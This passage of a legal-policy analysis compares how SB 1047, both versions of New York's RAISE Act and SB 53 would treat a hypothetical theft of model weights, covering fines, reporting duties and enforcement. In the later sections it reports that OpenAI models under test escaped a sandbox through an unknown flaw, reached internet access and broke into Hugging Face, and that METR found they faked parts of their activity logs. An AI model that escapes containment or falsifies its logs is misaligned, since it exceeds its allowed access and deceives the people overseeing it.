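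An auditor with access to confidential information could answer more of these questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies' safety and security. The second corresponds to "reasonable assurance", financial auditors' term for a higher degree of confidence than a limited review provides. For weight security, an auditor might inspect access logs and check that two people approved each transfer in a sample. This would show only that the company followed its procedures, and someone would have to try to steal the weights to test whether those procedures would stop a capable attacker.

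In August 2026, OpenAI asked for stricter rules than the one its framework was written to satisfy. It called for the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development (Fortune, 2026) and to make developers monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. Depending on the wording, such a law could restore the kind of duty to protect that California dropped after SB 1047.

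## One theft of weights under each of the four texts

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and computing power worth $200 million. While the company is still testing the model, a group working for a foreign government uses a contractor's login to copy the weights. The company discovers the theft three weeks later. So far it has led to no injuries. Some of the company's researchers work on the model in New York, so both versions of the RAISE Act apply.

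If each text were in force, the largest fine for a first violation would be $20 million under SB 1047, $10 million under RAISE as passed, and $1 million under SB 53 or RAISE as amended. The state's Attorney General would have to bring a civil suit and show that the developer more likely than not broke the law, and the theft alone would not prove that under any of the four texts.

### A $20 million fine under SB 1047

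The model exceeds SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, and the developer's revenue makes no difference. The Attorney General would mainly claim that the developer's protections were not reasonable or did not suit the risk.

The contractor's stolen login would help the state's case, because there are standard controls against stolen logins. A physical security key, for example, makes a copied password useless on its own. The Attorney General could also ask why a contractor's account could copy the weights without a second person's approval. If the group had instead used an unknown software flaw to get past all such controls, the company would probably have complied.

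The state could also claim that the company had failed to follow its own safety and security protocol. The enrolled text made senior staff responsible for compliance by contractors as well as employees, so the company could not excuse a contractor's lapse by saying that the contractor worked for another firm.

SB 1047 set the maximum fine at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one:

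- first violation: 10% × $200 million = $20 million;
- later violation: 30% × $200 million = $60 million.

These fines applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or "theft or misappropriation of property", or if it posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Since no one has been injured so far, the fine would depend mainly on whether the theft of the developer's own weights counts as theft of property.

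The bill's wording suggests that the company's own loss counts as harm to property. The bill refers to bodily harm "to another human" but does not say that the property must belong to another. Its definition of a safety incident also uses the words "theft" and "misappropriation" for weights. The company still has its own copy, but under California's trade-secret law, acquiring a secret by improper means is "misappropriation" whether or not the owner loses it.

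The company would reply that the fine exists to punish harm to the public, and that fining the victim of a theft is perverse. It might add that weights are protected as a trade secret only if their owner makes reasonable efforts to keep them secret, so proof of poor security would undermine the claim that anyone misappropriated a secret. That argument could weaken the company's own suit against the thieves, and it would not address the separate word "theft".

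The state probably has the better reading. If theft of the developer's weights did not count, the security clause would rarely lead to a fine before a thief used the model to do damage. But the Attorney General would still have to prove that the violation caused the theft. If the company lacked security keys but the group had bribed the contractor to approve each login, the lack of keys would not have caused the theft.

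Without that causal link, the state would have to show an imminent threat to public safety. This would be difficult if an intelligence service held the weights without visibly using them, but easier if the company's tests had shown that the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

SB 1047's other remedies did not depend on harm. A court could have ordered the company to fix its security and pay the state's legal costs. The bill also allowed monetary and punitive damages, though it is unclear whose losses the state could have claimed in this case.

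The company would have had to report the theft to the Attorney General if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The deadline would have been 72 hours after the company knew enough to reasonably believe that such an incident had occurred. The company might have argued that the theft added little risk because a government with its own weapons programmes would gain little from the model. The company's dangerous-capability test results would have been the best evidence for or against this.

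Failing to report the theft would rarely have led to a separate fine. Not reporting a theft cannot cause it, so the Attorney General would have had to show that the failure to report caused some later harm or posed an imminent threat.

### A $10 million fine under RAISE as passed

The company is a large developer under RAISE as passed because it has trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power. Only the cost of a model's final training run counts, so the case assumes the $200 million excludes failed experiments.

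The state's claim depends on whether the company has deployed a frontier model, because the act required no protocol before then. If the stolen model is the company's first frontier model and staff have only tested it, weak security did not violate the act. The state could have a claim if engineers were already using the model in their work, which counts as deployment, or if the company already sells an older frontier model, because that model's protocol had to cover the stolen one too.

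If a protocol was due, the Attorney General could argue that it described inadequate protections or that the company had not implemented it. Neither claim would require proof that the failure caused the theft. The company could blame the thieves or the contractor's employer, as the act expressly allowed, but this would not help much if the protocol was deficient.

The New York State Senate's text allowed court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, depending on severity. These maximums were fixed, whereas SB 1047's rose with the cost of training. For a model trained from scratch for just over $100 million, both bills would have allowed a fine of up to about $10 million for a first violation. If training had cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million in California and still $10 million in New York.

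If the theft provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", the company would have had to report it to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours. This duty applied even if the company had never deployed a model. Unlike SB 1047, the act allowed a fine for failing to report even if no harm resulted. If a court treated an inadequate protocol as the first violation and the missing report as a later one, the maximum fines would total $40 million. The act does not specify whether two violations in the same case count as a first and a later violation.

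### No clear violation under SB 53 or RAISE as amended

The company is a large frontier developer under both newer texts, because its revenue exceeds $500 million and it trained its model with more than 10^26 operations. It has not made the model available to customers, so the weights are "unreleased" on any reading. The group's copying is plainly an unauthorized transfer by an external party.

On the facts so far, the company has still broken neither law. The Attorney General would need to find that it broke a commitment in its framework, left out a required part of the framework, or made a false or misleading statement. Under SB 53, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the text of RAISE as amended, sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

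To prove a broken commitment, the state would need internal records, such as the list of accounts that could reach the weights. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws require incident reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted passages of their published documents for five years, but does not require them to keep access logs. If the company's systems had overwritten those logs during the three weeks before it noticed the theft, the Attorney General might be unable to prove which controls had been working.

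Neither law lists court orders among its remedies. But both leave other laws in place, and California's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. New York's Attorney General has a similar power over repeated or persistent illegality. A state that proved a company had broken its framework might therefore obtain an order requiring the company to repair its security.

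After notice and a hearing, New York's new office can also fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, for operating without a current disclosure statement. This fine does not depend on how well the company protects its weights.

The company would not have to report the theft under either law, because nobody has died or been injured. If someone were hurt as a result, the company would have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws also require a company to warn the authorities within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only once it has hurt someone, unless it fits another part of the definition, so the company could have good reason to fear an attack with the stolen model and still have no duty under these laws to warn anyone.

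California officials have already applied SB 53's reporting rule narrowly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office added that SB 53 was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

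That conclusion is open to question. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack. A theft of weights by human intruders would be simpler, because only the rule requiring death or injury would be relevant.

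| | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the law applies | Computing power and training cost | Computing power, training cost and New York link | Computing power and revenue | Computing power, revenue and New York link |
| Likeliest violation | Unreasonable protections | Inadequate or unimplemented protocol | Broken framework | Broken or insufficiently detailed framework |
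| Report due before anyone is hurt | Within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Within 72 hours, on a similar test | No | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $20 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violation | $60 million | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Does the fine require harm or an imminent threat? | Yes | No | No | No |
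| Court orders listed in the text | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### If the company promised a control it did not have

Suppose the company's framework said that two employees approve every transfer of unreleased weights, but managers had switched off the approval system for contractors' accounts. The company would now have violated SB 53 and could face a fine of up to $1 million. The Attorney General would not have to show that a second approver would have stopped the theft, although a court might consider the theft in judging how severe the violation was.

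If the company had also told the public that it was following its framework, that statement could be a second violation. SB 53 would allow another $1 million in penalties, and New York's maximum could rise by $3 million if a court treated the statement as a later violation. The company would not be liable for the statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but that defence would probably fail if the managers who switched off the system had also approved the statement.

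The maximum fines under SB 1047 and RAISE as passed would not change, but the Attorney General would have an easier case. Both bills required the company to implement its protocol, so the state could prove a violation without expert opinion about reasonable security. To collect a fine under SB 1047, the state would still have to prove that the missing approval caused the theft or posed an imminent threat.

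### If the framework was vague but true

Suppose instead that the framework stated only that the company "takes a risk-based approach to restricting access to weights and reviews its controls regularly". If that statement was true, the company would probably owe nothing under SB 53, even with poor security. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 amounts to just adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicating honestly about it.

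California may still ask for more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how much detail frameworks must include among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. But guidance could not restore a requirement that legislators removed from the bill, and the Attorney General would still need to persuade a court that the vague sentence did not satisfy the statute.

The state would have a better argument under New York's amended law, which requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles weight security. One general sentence would probably not meet that requirement, so the company could be fined up to $1 million for failing to publish a compliant document, though it could avoid the fine by describing its weak controls in detail.

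The same sentence would more clearly have violated RAISE as passed, since a protocol that describes hardly any protections cannot show that they would reduce the risk. It would also have failed to meet SB 1047's requirement that a third party be able to check compliance. But vague wording does not cause a theft, so a fine under SB 1047 would have depended on the company's actual security.

### If the company earned $300 million

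With $300 million in revenue, the company would not need a framework under SB 53 or RAISE as amended, and neither law would allow the fines described here. SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the company could not be fined under it even for making a false statement about catastrophic risk or for ignoring a framework it had voluntarily published.

The company would need a framework, however, if its parent company earned another $250 million, because affiliates' revenue counts.

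Under SB 1047 and RAISE as passed, the company would face the same duties and maximum fines as before, because the model and its training cost are unchanged. But a $20 million fine would be almost 7 percent of the company's annual revenue instead of 1 percent.

| Facts | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $20 million, if unreasonable security caused the theft or posed an imminent threat | $10 million, if a protocol was due and was inadequate or unimplemented | None without a further violation | None without a further violation |
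| Promised control missing | $20 million, if its absence caused the theft or posed an imminent threat | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Framework vague but true | Same as the original case | $10 million, with an easier case for the state | Probably none | Possibly $1 million |
| Revenue of $300 million | Same as the original case | Same as the original case | None | None |

Each amount is the maximum for a single first violation. For the rows on RAISE as passed, the assumption is that the company had deployed a frontier model and that its vague framework counts as its protocol.

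California may eventually close the gap for smaller companies. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training onwards and expand incident reporting. Legislators have not enacted them. If they did and the standards covered weight security, the $300 million company could again have a duty to protect its weights. Broader reporting rules could also make a theft reportable before anyone was hurt.

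### The fines compared with the cost of security

For the $2 billion company, a $1 million fine is 0.05 percent of annual revenue and 0.5 percent of the model's computing cost. SB 1047's $20 million fine would be 1 percent of revenue and 10 percent of the computing cost.

The cost of strong security depends heavily on the attacker and on how a company trains its models. If one security engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, the maximum fine under SB 53 would cover two engineers for a year, and the maximum under SB 1047 would cover 40. Isolating the machines that hold the weights would also require equipment and slow down researchers, so the SB 53 fine would cover only a small part of the cost.

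The comparison is even less favourable to the law before a theft, because the company does not know whether it will ever have to pay. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone steals the weights and the Attorney General then wins a maximum fine. The expected yearly cost of the fine would be:

- SB 1047: 5% × $20 million = $1 million;
- RAISE as passed: 5% × $10 million = $500,000;
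- SB 53 and RAISE as amended: 5% × $1 million = $50,000.

Under the newer laws, a company that considered only the fine would spend at most $50,000 a year, a tenth of the cost of one engineer, to remove that risk.

Companies have other reasons to protect a $200 million model. A rival with a copy could take their customers, and news of a theft could drive away investors. These reasons are strongest when the thief is a competitor. If an intelligence service keeps the weights secret and later uses them in an attack, other people may bear most of the harm, so the company has less reason of its own to prevent the theft. A larger fine would matter most in that case.

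### Enforcement under SB 53 so far

By early December 2026, no public suit for a penalty under SB 53 over weight security had come to light, and public complaints under the law had concerned other subjects. The Midas Project filed a complaint about safeguards in February, then alleged in September that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its latest models, including assessments of the danger of losing control of them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

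The investigation most closely related to weight security is the one into the Hugging Face intrusion. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. It is unclear whether any resulting case would rely on SB 53.

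Nobody has reported that the intrusion exposed OpenAI's weights, but it revealed a weakness relevant to protecting them. According to KQED, the models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. A thief inside the same network might have used that route to send data out. OpenAI's framework describes isolated environments that restrict outgoing data "by default", so the Attorney General could examine whether the company had followed that description. The models' escape would not by itself prove that the company had failed to do so.

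The subpoena also shows that the state can demand documents even when a company had no duty to report an incident. But the Attorney General knew to investigate because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the intrusion. In the invented case, only the company, its contractor and the thieves may know about the theft. The public can submit incident reports through the state's portal, but outsiders would seldom learn of a theft before someone misused the model.

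From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summaries would not have to include a theft that has hurt nobody.
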